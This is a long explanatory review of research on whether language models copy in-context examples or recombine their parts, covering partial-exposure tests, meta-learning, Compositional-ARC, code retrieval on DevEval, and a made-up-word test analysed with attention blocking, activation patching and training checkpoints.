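| Correct out of 24 | Short, first answer | Supported, first answer | Short, two tries | Supported, two tries |
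|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting eight bars | 0 | 12 | 0 | 13 |
| Frames nested five deep | 15 | 16 | 19 | 24 |

Adding an example with eight bars led to 12 new successes on sorting, a large effect, but many of them could be due simply to the example showing how big the answer should be. In an earlier run with shorter examples, only 3 of 24 outputs for eight bars had the right dimensions. For nested frames, Engdahl and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly failed to extend the rule to a new depth, since one deeper example brought it to 24 out of 24. But that score depends on giving the model two tries, and the gain on first answers was only one grid.

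They also tested whether the model could carry out two operations at once, by having it change a small pattern and move it to a marked cell:

| Operation | Alone | With the move |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate | 72/72 | 72/72 |
| Reflect | 72/72 | 47/72 |
| Swap two colours | 26/72 | 0/72 |

The model could also do the move alone on all 72 grids. The combinations in the last column weren't held out, because their examples showed the two operations together. This is the easiest of the four conditions, and the model still failed on about a third of the reflections. The colour swap is harder to interpret, because the model could do it alone on all 24 grids of one family of patterns but on only 2 of the 48 in the other two families. A failure on those two families with the move added may have nothing to do with combining operations.

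### Retrieved code and the reuse of names

Programming assistants often search a project for relevant code and add it to the prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?*, compared such examples with random ones and with none. They used 1,427 tasks from DevEval, a benchmark in which a model writes a missing function for a real software project. Each prompt with retrieved or random examples had five pieces of code, never including the missing function. The scores are the share of tasks in which the model's only attempt passed the tests:

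| Examples | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen-7B | Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 11.4% | 15.2% | 12.9% |
| Random | 16.2% | 12.8% | 16.8% | 13.3% |
| Retrieved by keywords | 25.2% | 18.6% | 26.7% | 20.1% |
| Retrieved by similar meaning | 37.6% | 24.7% | 36.8% | 23.4% |
| The correct solution | 84.5% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

Random examples added at most 1.5 points, so the gain from retrieved ones comes from their content and not from having some code in the prompt. In the last row, the models failed on 15–27% of the tasks even when the prompt contained the answer, so the ceiling can be well below 100%.

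Much of the gain appears to be ordinary reuse. A function in a real project usually has to call other functions in the same project, and a model can't guess their names. In one case, Qwen-32B used a class that didn't exist when it was working without examples. With retrieved code, it found the right functions and wrote a correct answer. A programmer should call existing functions by their proper names, so this reuse isn't copying in the sense of repeating something the task doesn't require.

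Li and colleagues also found real copying. When a project had another function with the same name as the missing one, a model sometimes repeated that function as its answer.

A third source of gain, more awkward for an evaluator, is that retrieval can add tests for the missing functions to the prompt. DevEval scores an answer by running unit tests, short programs that check a function's output. Retrieval by meaning brought in 52–67% of the tests for the missing functions, compared with 2% for retrieval by keywords. In one case, a test in the prompt contained the exact text the output had to begin with, and Qwen-32B got the task right only when the prompt included that test. Programmers do read tests, so this isn't cheating, but it reveals part of the answer.

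Two experiments give a rough idea of how much names and tests matter. In the first, Li and colleagues used the 586 tasks with at least two tests. They added one test and the names from the correct solution to the prompts with keyword retrieval. Qwen-32B's score rose from 22.2% to 28.7%, compared with 31.2% for retrieval by meaning, so names and tests accounted for about 70% of the difference between the two kinds of retrieval. They probably contribute less in practice, because retrieval by meaning finds only about two-thirds of the names a solution needs.

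In the second, they renamed the functions and variables in the retrieved code to `function0`, `var0` and so on. Qwen-32B fell from 36.8% to 26.9%, losing almost half of its gain from the examples. Removing the indentation lowered the score by less than 2 points, and rewriting the loops lowered it by about 2. However, renaming both hides the names that the model needs to call and makes the code harder to understand.

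By contrast, examples didn't significantly improve any of the four models on 362 problems from LeetCode, a site for programming puzzles that need no outside code. Here the examples were solved puzzles similar to the test item. Qwen-32B solved 55% of the Python versions with no examples, 54% with random ones and 52–57% with retrieved ones. Li and colleagues also measured similarity with CodeBLEU and found that the models' answers didn't become more like the examples in the prompt. This is some evidence against copying, but it comes from the benchmark where the examples didn't help, so it is weak evidence about copying on DevEval.

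### One change in score, several possible causes

These experiments can all show that the examples matter, and sometimes which part of them matters, but not how a model uses them. Suppose the code for the robot's board uses invented symbols and only one example contains a washer. If the evaluator removes that example, a model that recombines values will fail because it no longer knows the symbol for "washer". A model that would have copied the example and changed the colour will also fail, so both scores drop by the same amount.

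A third possibility is that the model uses the examples as evidence about which known task the prompt calls for, without copying them or building anything new. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) develop a theory of this kind in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. Under their assumptions, the model's error shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, down to a floor set by the model's own imperfections. The rate of decrease depends on the rival task that is hardest to rule out. Covering examples would also raise the score under this account, because they rule out more rival tasks than unrelated examples do.

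Removing an example is more informative when copying and recombining would give different answers. Yang and colleagues used such prompts and found that deleting the nearest example specifically weakened the copied answer, while deleting unrelated lines had little effect.

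## Models trained from scratch on controlled data

Because no one can check which combinations a pretrained model has already seen, some researchers train a small network from random weights on data they generate themselves. They know every item in the training data, so they can be sure which combinations are new to the network. They can also change the training data and measure how that affects recombination, which is rarely possible with a large model.

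*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) uses this control to test small transformers on a rule where a cell's next value depends on whether the number of filled cells around it is odd or even. Changing any one of the surrounding cells flips the answer, so the patterns most similar to a new one have the opposite answer, and any method that predicts from similar cases gets it wrong. The transformers could still learn to predict the value correctly.

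A new combination may do the same thing as one seen in training, so even a complete list of the training items isn't enough to tell whether a test requires recombination. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (2026), only 6 of 212 held-out pairs of grid operations computed a new transformation. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that this kind of overlap strongly predicts a model's score.

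### The partial exposure test

Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted an experiment from cognitive psychology. Each object has one of two colours and one of two shapes, which makes four combinations. Green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner sees three of the combinations and has to name the fourth, a green circle.

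| Object | Label | What it shares with the green circle |
|---|---|---|
| Green diamond | dax | Colour |
| Purple circle | fep | Shape |
| Purple diamond | fep | Nothing |

A rule-based learner looks for the feature that determines the label. Shape can't be that feature because diamonds can be dax or fep, but colour correctly separates all three examples. An exemplar-based learner compares the green circle with each stored example on every feature, and the circle is equally close to the green diamond and the purple circle.

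| Learner | Answer for the green circle |
|---|---|
| Rule-based | dax |
| Exemplar-based | dax or fep, equally often |

Without the purple diamond, colour and shape would predict the labels equally well, and even a rule-based learner would have to guess. The diamond doesn't help the exemplar-based learner, because it shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle.

A learner might also guess because it never learned about colour at all. To check for this, Dasgupta and colleagues ran a version with no circles in training, in which both kinds of learner should say "dax". They then calculated

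exemplar bias = accuracy with no circles in training − accuracy with purple circles in training

A purely rule-based learner scores 0. The more the purple circles mislead the learner, the higher the score.

With only two properties, the weak and strict tests from the robot's board are the same, because an example that shares two properties with the test item is identical to it. However, a rule-based learner here only has to ignore shape, whereas recombining properties on the board means solving the same kind of problem for every argument of `put` at once. The colour argument, for example, should depend only on the colour word. A model that writes "yellow" because the component and the cell match an earlier example is relying on irrelevant properties.

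Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, with the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews that did. When the word appeared in training only in reviews with the opposite sentiment to the test reviews, accuracy fell to 30%. That is well below chance, so a tie between two similar examples can't fully explain the result. In a separate check, the network learned to detect "film" more easily than sentiment, which probably explains part of the drop.

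In an experiment with photographs of celebrities, an image network recognised 75% of blond men as men when its training photographs contained no blond people, but only 60% when they included blond women. Leaving out relevant data therefore improved accuracy, which led to the odd practical advice to discard some of it. Accuracy also tended to fall for pairs of features that were equally easy to learn, so ease of learning can't be the whole explanation.

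### Rules from weights, similarity from context

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, used the same test to compare how a transformer generalizes from what it learns in training and from what it reads in its prompt. Each item has one feature that decides its label, with value A or B, and a second feature with value X or W. The model sees AX and AW with one label and BW with another, then has to label BX. The rule-based answer is BW's label, because both items have B.

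| Where the model saw the three combinations | Earlier training | Label for BX |
|---|---|---|
| In its training data | None | BW's label |
| In its prompt | In-context tasks that either strategy solves | AX's or BW's, equally often |
| In its prompt | In-context tasks that require the rule | BW's label |

In the second row, the model might have been guessing at random. To check, Chan and colleagues added a third label to the prompt, attached to unrelated examples. A model guessing at random would have used it about as often as the other two.

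They also showed BW twice as often as the other combinations, so that both labels were equally common. A model that counted matches should have favoured BW's label by two to one, since BX shares B with two examples and X with only one. But the results were the same without the repetition, so the number of similar examples apparently didn't matter much.

The third row matters most for tests of in-context learning. Training on tasks that required a rule removed the preference for similar examples, so that preference wasn't a fixed property of transformers.

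Chan and colleagues gave language models a version of the test with colour words, shape words and nonsense labels. A model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, one with 7 billion was less so, and one with 1 billion behaved almost exactly like an exemplar-based learner. The researchers suggest that training on ordinary language favours rule-like generalisation and that larger models learn this better. Enlarging their transformers trained on synthetic data did not have the same effect, though these may not have been large enough. The language models are long out of date, so the trend is more useful than the individual results.

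*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2025) appears to report the opposite. In its task, an animal's colour gives one coordinate of a location and its species gives the other. There are five colours and five species, and the network sees nine of the 25 pairs. A network that learned these nine pairs by changing its weights did badly on the other 16. But after training on many such tasks, a network could recombine colours and species from examples in its input, with its weights frozen.

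The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. Chan and colleagues' model had to ignore a feature, while Russin and colleagues' had to use both features and join the results. In both studies, how a network used its prompt also depended on the tasks it was trained on. Neither result shows that weights or prompts are always better for recombination.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

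If practice determines how a network uses its prompt, researchers can try to train it to recombine. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) did this with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means training a network on many small tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones.

Each task has its own invented language. "Dax" might mean a red circle, and "fep" might mean "repeat the previous circle three times", so "dax fep" is three red circles. The network reads up to 14 solved examples and has to translate new phrases. The words and rules change across 100,000 training tasks, so memorising what "dax" means does not help.

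The network also has to reproduce the answers to the solved examples, which Lake and Baroni say is important for successful training. A network may have to learn to find and reuse one example before it can combine parts of several.

Their transformer has about 1.4 million weights. In the best training run, it got every item right on a test on which people scored 81%. On SCAN's "jump" test, the same kind of transformer got 99.3% of items wrong with ordinary training and 0.2% wrong with meta-learning. The transformer trained with meta-learning still got everything wrong on SCAN commands with longer outputs and on COGS sentences with new structures.

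Later work found failures on problems closer to the original test. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, a 2025 critique, reports several examples that the network couldn't combine reliably. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, kept the examples from the original test and generated 100 new phrases to translate. They tried each phrase with every assignment of words to colours. The network translated 51 phrases correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

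Some of those phrases may have had more than one reasonable reading. In one that Goodale and Mascarenhas examined closely, the network gave the intended answer for 46% of the assignments and an answer that fits a different grouping of the words for another 24%. The remaining 30% of its answers fit neither reading. Accuracy also depended heavily on which colour appeared only on its own in the examples. It was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, though no rule treated the colours differently.

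The network's training included rules that repeat something two to eight times, but the network couldn't learn a word for "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained new networks without any rule of length four, those networks couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, even though their training included rules of length three and five.

Lake and Baroni acknowledged in 2023 that their method works only when a new task resembles the training tasks, so the failure at nine is not very surprising. The failures on ordinary phrases and at four are more damaging. No one has tested people on the new phrases, but it is hard to imagine someone who can repeat a word three or five times but not four.

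### Shuffled examples from SCAN, COGS and GeoQuery

Lake and Baroni had to write a generator for their invented languages. Han and Padó (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization*, tried a method that needs no knowledge of a dataset's structure. They made each new set of problems by shuffling the training examples and joining them into one long sequence, then trained an eight-layer transformer to predict each answer from the examples before it.

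On SCAN, they also trained networks with shuffled output symbols, so that "jump" could stand for different actions in different sequences. They didn't do this for COGS or for GeoQuery, a set of database questions in English, because the vocabularies were too large. At test time, they drew the prompt's examples at random from only the training set.

The SCAN tests keep the frequencies of individual words similar in training and testing but make the combinations as different as possible. These are the shares of answers that were completely right:

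| Test | Ordinary training | Random sequences | Random sequences, shuffled symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, split 1 | 21.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% |
| SCAN, split 2 | 25.6% | 53.3% | 74.8% |
| SCAN, split 3 | 19.7% | 50.7% | 38.7% |
| COGS | 51.9% | 75.7% | – |
| GeoQuery | 37.4% | 40.8% | – |

The gains on SCAN are large, but training on sequences could help even if the network ignored the other examples at test time. Han and Padó therefore varied the number of examples in the prompt. On SCAN, more examples led to better scores, so the network was using them. On COGS, more examples clearly helped only the network trained on the longest sequences, and part of the gain there probably came from better learning in the weights.

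Shuffling the symbols helped on two SCAN splits and hurt on the third. When Han and Padó filled the prompts with examples from the test distribution, the networks with shuffled symbols could benefit from them, while the others showed no clear ability to do so. If a network can memorise what "jump" means, training does less to teach it to find the meaning in the prompt. Spilsbury and colleagues' network for gSCAN also needed shuffled symbols to use its examples well.

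GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, still benefited from this practice after pretraining. It scored 42.8% on the first SCAN split after ordinary fine-tuning and 84.7% after fine-tuning on sequences.

### Separating the task from its execution

In-context practice doesn't always lead to recombination. Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, built numerical tasks from six modules. Each module is a set of weights for a tiny network that turns 16 numbers into one, and each task mixes two modules:

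W = z₁θ₁ + z₂θ₂ + … + z₆θ₆

Here θ₁ to θ₆ are the modules, W is the resulting set of weights before rescaling, and the z values give the amount of each module. Four of the z values are zero, so each task combines two modules. A transformer reads inputs and outputs from one task and predicts the output for a new input. The researchers trained it on 12 of the 15 possible pairs of modules and tested it on the other three.

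The transformer did fairly well on the 12 training pairs but failed on the new ones. The researchers then used only the training pairs to fit a linear probe, a simple formula that reads information from a network's internal activity. The probe could also recover the z values for the new pairs, so the transformer had evidently identified which modules were involved but still couldn't produce the right output.

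Kobayashi and colleagues then separated reading the examples from calculating the answer. The transformer reads the examples and produces a short code. A hypernetwork turns the code into the weights of a small network, which calculates the answer. The code is a bottleneck because everything the model has learned from the examples must pass through it. This model succeeded on the new pairs.

The hypernetwork had a large advantage because it has the same form as the process that generated the data. It failed completely on tasks that weren't made from the six modules, while the ordinary transformer had some success on them. An explicit construction shows that the ordinary transformer could have represented the same solution, but it didn't learn it in training.

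The bottleneck also needed the right training pairs. The researchers compared two sets of six:

| Training pairs | Connected? | New pairs with the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6, 6–1 | Yes | Generalises |
| 1–2, 2–3, 1–3, 4–5, 5–6, 4–6 | No | Much worse |

In the second set, modules 1 to 3 never occur with modules 4 to 6, so training includes no examples of the two groups interacting. Shi and colleagues' training data has the same gap, which may be part of why their programs that mix two groups of operations are hard.

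*Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) reports a similar effect with rules made from several components. When every pair of components in a new rule had occurred together in training, models did far better than a baseline with no information about the rule. When they had not, a model given a description of the rule scored 34.6%, which was 17.5 points below the baseline, while a model given examples of the rule scored 13 points above the baseline. The description seems to have misled the first model.

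### Prompts that teach the parts first

The examples in a prompt can also be arranged like a lesson, with the parts first and the combination afterwards. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, tested this with arithmetic modulo 59, in which only the remainder after division by 59 counts. The prompt first shows values of aˣ, then values of bˣ, and finally the double exponential:

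y = b^(aˣ) mod 59

The model is never given a and b and has to infer them from the examples. If a = 2, b = 6 and x = 3, then 2³ = 8, and 6⁸ leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 4.

A model can't solve these problems by feeding the answer from the first task into the second. For x = 6, the first task gives 64 mod 59 = 5. But powers modulo 59 repeat every 58 steps, so the correct exponent is 64 mod 58 = 6, which gives the right answer, 46. Using 5 gives 47. The model has to work out what the examples reveal about a and use that in a slightly different calculation.

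Lee and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on 80% of the pairs of a and b and tested them on the rest. They trained one group on prompts with the lesson structure, for instance ten examples of each part and four of the combination. They trained the other group on prompts with 24 examples of the combination, and on separate prompts with the single exponentials.

Models trained with the lesson structure could usually solve the first double exponential in a prompt without having seen a solved one. The other models had no information about how to solve it. They improved as they saw more examples, but still made more errors at the end of the prompt than the models trained with the lesson structure.

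The researchers then gave the models misleading prompts, in which the single exponentials used one pair of numbers and the double exponentials used another. Models trained with four or eight examples of the combination failed, and the solved double exponentials in the prompt didn't help them, which is strong evidence that they were using the parts. A model trained with only four examples of each part and 16 of the combination improved slightly as it worked through the prompt. It seems to have used the parts for the first answer and then relied partly on the solved combinations.

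Results from linear probes fit this account. The probes could easily read the intermediate values from the models trained with lessons, but had much more difficulty with the others. Lee and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational, because a probe can find information that a model doesn't use.

### Compositional-ARC

In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied Lake and Baroni's method to visual puzzles on a 10×10 grid. An object's shape, its colour and the presence of a particular neighbour each trigger a change. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects might move down one cell, green objects flip, and objects near a grey diagonal grow upwards. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle.

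The prompt has 12 examples, six showing one transformation and six showing two. The test object triggers all three transformations. Because the examples already show each pair, this is a weak test, like the ones on the robot's board. The researchers also kept the test puzzles' sets of three transformations out of training.

For comparison, they ran an easier version with three examples of the full combination. The table shows the share of grids that were right in every cell:

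| Model | Examples show the full combination | Examples show one or two changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8-billion-weight puzzle model | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same, with test-time training | – | 78.2% |
| 5.7-million-weight meta-learning model | 99.9% | 78.3% |

Test-time training fine-tunes a model on the examples in the test prompts before it answers. With this training, the puzzle model caught up with a network less than a thousandth of its size, although the smaller network had a higher average across four ways of dividing the data, at 86.7%.

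The comparison with the general-purpose models is uneven because the small network had been trained on 82,908 puzzles of this kind, while the others had to read grids as lists of numbers and work out the task. GPT-4o and Gemini failed most puzzles even when the examples showed the full combination, so their low scores in the last column are weak evidence about recombination. The drop for o3-mini is better evidence because that model could often solve this easier version. In over 30% of its errors on the harder version, it made only one of the three changes. All three are early models by the standards of late 2026, and their scores shouldn't be taken as a guide to current ones.

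Mondorf and colleagues also trained versions of the small network with something missing:

| Training and examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86.7% |
| No examples of single changes | 75.3% |
| No copying practice | 69.1% |
| No examples of two changes at once | 21.0% |

The last row is close to a strict test, because the examples show each change only on its own. So most of the network's success on new combinations of three depended on seeing the combinations of two, although results in the last row varied widely between data splits. The drop without copying practice supports Lake and Baroni's view that a network benefits from learning to copy as well as to recombine.

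### What carries over to large pretrained models

These experiments identify training conditions that lead to recombination. They don't show whether a given commercial model recombines properties or copies examples, because its training data is secret, far more varied and mostly not designed to teach recombination. The small networks are also specialised. Lake and Baroni's network has a vocabulary of a few invented words and colours, and can't process instructions in English.

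Direct evidence about larger models is mixed. Russin and colleagues found that existing language models could recombine the two properties in their colour-and-animal task from examples in the prompt. Like people, the models did better when related examples came together. But GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's invented languages, and the general-purpose models did very badly on Compositional-ARC. Success with one kind of material evidently didn't guarantee success with another, at least for models of that period.

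Ordinary text may give models some of the practice that these researchers designed into their training data. Lee and colleagues note that textbooks and instructions often explain the parts of something before putting them together, and Chan and colleagues make a similar suggestion about rules in language. Both ideas are plausible, but testing them properly would require pretraining large models on text with and without that structure.

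The test designs transfer more easily than the results. In 2026, researchers gave pretrained models prompts that show three of four combinations, as in the partial exposure test. Lee and colleagues' misleading lessons can also be used without access to a model's weights. On the robot's board, an evaluator could replace the words in the code with invented symbols and change the symbol for "red" in the one example that shows it. If the model then writes the changed symbol for a red washer, it must have taken the colour from that example rather than from its training.

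## Prompts in which the copied and the combined answer differ

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published a test in which copying and recombining lead to different answers on every item. It uses made-up words with made-up endings, so a model can't know the answers from its training. Tests with made-up words go back to 1958, when the psychologist Jean Berko asked children for the plural of "wug". A shortened prompt contains this information:

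| Meaning | Word | Form |
|---|---|---|
| big | trum | trum-or |
| small | dap | dap-il |
| many | pab | pab-nak |
| one | fen | fen-um |
| big, one | zud | zud-or-um |
| small, many | vok | vok-il-nak |
| small, one | gib | gib-il-um |
| big, many | wug | ? |

The first four lines give each property value its own ending. The next three show three of the four combinations, and the last line asks for the fourth on a new word. A model that combines the two endings writes "wug-or-nak", while one that copies the "big one" example and changes only the word writes "wug-or-um".

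Like the partial exposure test, this test shows three of the four combinations, but the answer depends on both properties instead of one. Changing one part of an example never gives the right form, because the word and at least one ending have to change.

Two examples tie for nearest, since "small many" also shares a value with the request. Copying that one would give "wug-il-nak". Yang and colleagues treat only the example with the same first ending as the nearest. This makes sense for a model that writes from left to right, because once it has written "wug-or", the only ending that has followed "-or" in the prompt is "-um".

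In the real prompts, each of the seven kinds of line appears twice, on different words, and the resulting 14 lines are in random order. A program picks new words, new endings and a new missing combination for every prompt.

### The margin and P(copy)

A model assigns a probability to any text that could come next, so an evaluator can compare the two answers even if the model would write neither. Yang and colleagues define the margin m as

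m = log p(correct) − log p(copied)

and the copied answer's share of the two probabilities as

P(copy) = p(copied) / (p(copied) + p(correct)) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

If the correct form has a probability of 3% and the copied form 1%, then m = log 3 ≈ 1.1 and P(copy) = 0.25. A positive margin means the model gives the correct form a higher probability than the copied one. The margin is measured in nats, and each extra nat multiplies the ratio of the correct form's probability to the copied form's by about 2.7.

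P(copy) would still be 0.25 if the two probabilities were 0.003% and 0.001%, so it doesn't show whether the model would write either form. Two further measures are used for this: how often the correct form ranks first among the four possible pairs of endings, which would happen 25% of the time by chance, and how often the model writes the correct form unaided.

### Results for 17 models

Yang and colleagues tested 17 models on 320 prompts each. Six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at 0.30 or below, and three were in between. These are nine of them:

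| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranks first | Writes the correct form | Writes the copied form | Writes only one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.91 | 3% | 1% | 13% | 56% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% | 33% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 3% | 83% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.50 | 34% | 6% | 5% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% | 63% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.16 | 79% | 33% | 2% | 62% |
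| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 95% | 72% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% | 4% |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Pythia-12B strongly favors the copied form and Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many parameters, strongly favors the correct one. Size seems to matter within the Qwen3 family, where P(copy) falls from 0.50 to 0.09, 0.01 and 0.00 as the models grow from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. But the five Pythia models show no such trend, and the 12B version has a higher P(copy) than the 1.4B version.

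The Pythia models rank the correct form first far less often than random guessing would, which means they systematically rank wrong forms above it.

Choosing the right form is also much easier than writing it. OLMo-2-7B ranks it first on 69% of prompts but writes it on only 30%. Copying explains little of the gap, because the model writes the copied form just 4% of the time. It far more often writes one ending and stops, as in "wug-or". Liu and colleagues' models made a similar mistake, carrying out only one of two operations. The prompt may make stopping after one ending more likely, since eight of its 14 lines show a word with a single ending.

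A high P(copy) likewise doesn't mean that a model usually outputs the copied form. Pythia-410M has the highest P(copy) of all the models but outputs the copied form on only 13% of prompts. An evaluator who reported only P(copy) would describe the model's preference correctly but misidentify its most common error.

### Blocking attention and deleting lines

To find out which part of the prompt controls the answer, Yang and colleagues left the prompt unchanged but stopped the model from attending to particular words while it answered. In the prompt above, they would block attention to either the "-um" in the nearest example or the word "many" in the request.

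| Model | Margin m with the full prompt | Change after blocking the nearest example's ending | Change after blocking the requested value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | −3.2 | +5.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −0.2 | +2.9 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +3.8 | +1.9 | −7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +5.4 | +1.0 | −7.8 |

The nearest example has more influence on Pythia-12B's answer, and the requested value has more influence on the other three models' answers. Blocking two unrelated lines changed m by no more than about 0.2. Yang and colleagues combine the two effects into one number, D, the size of the nearest example's effect minus the size of the requested value's effect, averaged over prompts. A positive D means the nearest example has more influence.

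The figures for Pythia are somewhat too large because they were calculated in a low-precision number format. With higher precision, D for Pythia-12B on a new set of prompts fell from 3.7 to 1.9. The sign of D stayed the same for every Pythia model checked.

The Pythia models might just favour the most common ending. In the full prompts, the copied ending appears on six lines and the correct one on four. Blocking the nearest example hides two of the six, leaving four of each, so a model that relied only on frequency would favour neither. But Pythia-2.8B went from −2.1 to +2.6, clearly favouring the correct ending, so frequency can't be the whole explanation.

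Blocking also reveals a tendency to copy in models that normally don't. When Qwen3-8B couldn't attend to the requested value, its margin fell from +8.9 to −1.5. Without that word, the request fits both forms equally well, and the model favored the form whose pair of endings had already appeared.

Deleting lines from the prompt had similar effects. Deleting the nearest example raised Pythia-2.8B's margin by 3.3 nats, enough to make the correct form the more probable answer, while deleting unrelated lines changed it by only 0.05. Removing the nearest example barely changed Qwen3-8B's margin, as expected if the model makes little use of that example. When the prompt contained only single endings, and so no combined form to copy, P(copy) for the Pythia models was still between 0.32 and 0.46, not much better than an even split.

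### Activation patching and attention heads

A model may give the copied answer because it didn't use the requested value, or because it used the value but couldn't build the form. Activation patching can help distinguish these cases. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it as overwriting some of a model's internal activity during one run with activity saved from a run on a different input. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". If moving the activity at one position from the first run into the second changes the answer to "Paris", that activity was enough to produce the answer.

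Yang and colleagues ran each prompt a second time with the other value in the request, such as "one" instead of "many". They then moved the model's internal representation of that word into the original run and checked whether the model wrote the full form for the replacement value.

| Model | The replacement asks for a combination in the prompt | The replacement asks for the missing combination |
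|---|---|---|
| Pythia models | 59–69% | at most 8% |
| Models with a low P(copy) | 85–100% | 26% (OLMo-2-7B) to 91% (Qwen3-8B) |

The request did affect the Pythia models' output, since they usually wrote the new form when the prompt already contained it, but they mostly failed when they had to construct it. The comparison between models isn't perfectly fair, because Yang and colleagues made the swap after layer 4 in every model, a layer chosen to suit Pythia-1.4B. But this should have favoured Pythia, so it can't explain Pythia's low scores.

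They also looked for attention heads, the small units that carry out attention, that were responsible for copying. In each model, they disabled the five heads that contributed most to the copied form. This raised the margin by 0.7 to 2.0 nats in Pythia-1.4B, Qwen3-1.7B and several checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B's training, but by only 0.06 in Qwen3-8B. Blocking attention to the nearest ending usually had a much larger effect, so copying depends on more than a few heads.

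A separate experiment disrupted the 16 heads in Pythia-2.8B that were best at continuing a repeated sequence. The model's accuracy fell from 81% to 56% on combinations shown in the prompt and rose only from 5% to 11% on missing ones. The copy-bias study found that pruning neurons often raised accuracy, but its tasks, such as forming plurals, didn't require the model to join two rules from the prompt. Here, weakening the copying left most models without another way to produce the right answer.

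### The order of events during training

The developers of OLMo-2-7B released copies of the model from many points in its training, so Yang and colleagues could date each change. The amounts below are the tokens of text that the model had trained on:

| Change in OLMo-2-7B | Training tokens |
|---|---|
| Starts its answer with the requested new word | 11 billion |
| Gets the first ending right when asked for it alone | 76 billion |
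| Writes at least half of the combinations in the prompt | 224 billion |
| Gets the second ending right when asked for it alone | 338 billion |
| Requested value gains more control than the nearest ending | 336–630 billion |
| Ranks the missing form first more often than chance | about 1.5 trillion |
| Writes the missing form on at least 15% of prompts | about 3.6 trillion |

Most of these dates come from curves fitted to the scores, and the accuracy date was 1.8 trillion tokens with a second set of prompts. The thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, though a stricter threshold for the last row would only have made its date later.

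Accuracy on missing combinations barely improved over the first trillion tokens, even though the model learned every part of the task in that time and began to respond more to the request than to the nearest example. By 630 billion tokens, it favored the copied and combined answers about equally, but its accuracy was still below chance.

Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* reports a similar delay as the number of examples in a prompt increases. In three model families, attention heads that apply abstract rules were already working before the models reached high accuracy. Patching in activity from prompts with a different number of examples raised one-example accuracy from 17% to 88%. This concerns learning within a prompt, not during training, but it also suggests that a model with a low score can still have a partly working ability.

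Yang and colleagues checked for this order in 17 training runs, seven of which ended above chance. In all seven, D had turned negative at least once by the time accuracy first exceeded chance in the saved models. None of the other ten runs had a lasting shift. However, only three of the successful runs (OLMo-2-7B, OLMo-3-7B and Comma) met all of their criteria for the order of events, and two of those came from the same laboratory. An older OLMo model was a clear exception, because its D stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion tokens, well after its fitted accuracy had passed chance at 1.6 trillion.

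The amount of training doesn't explain which runs succeeded. Comma passed chance after about 0.7 trillion tokens, while OLMoE, which uses only about a billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time, hadn't after 5 trillion.

A model can also learn the task in a different order. When Yang and colleagues trained Pythia-1.4B directly on these prompts, accuracy rose above chance within 10 or 20 steps, and D turned negative at step 20. The task therefore doesn't require the long delay seen in some ordinary training runs.

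### Training on definitions and questions

To find out what kind of training produces the change, Yang and colleagues took a partly trained version of SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, and trained it on another billion tokens. In one condition, they replaced 3% of the text with artificial documents. Each contained definitions of a few endings, examples of some combinations, and questions about other combinations with their answers. The words and endings differed from those in the test.

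| After the extra training | P(copy) | Writes the missing form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | about 0.84 | 1.3% |
| Ordinary text with 3% artificial documents | 0.006 | 99.4% |

Most of the change in preference took only 50 million tokens, and the model's predictions of ordinary text got no worse. Real passages that define a term and later use it had no such effect, so seeing definitions evidently wasn't enough. But the artificial documents closely resembled the test, so a large improvement on it isn't surprising.

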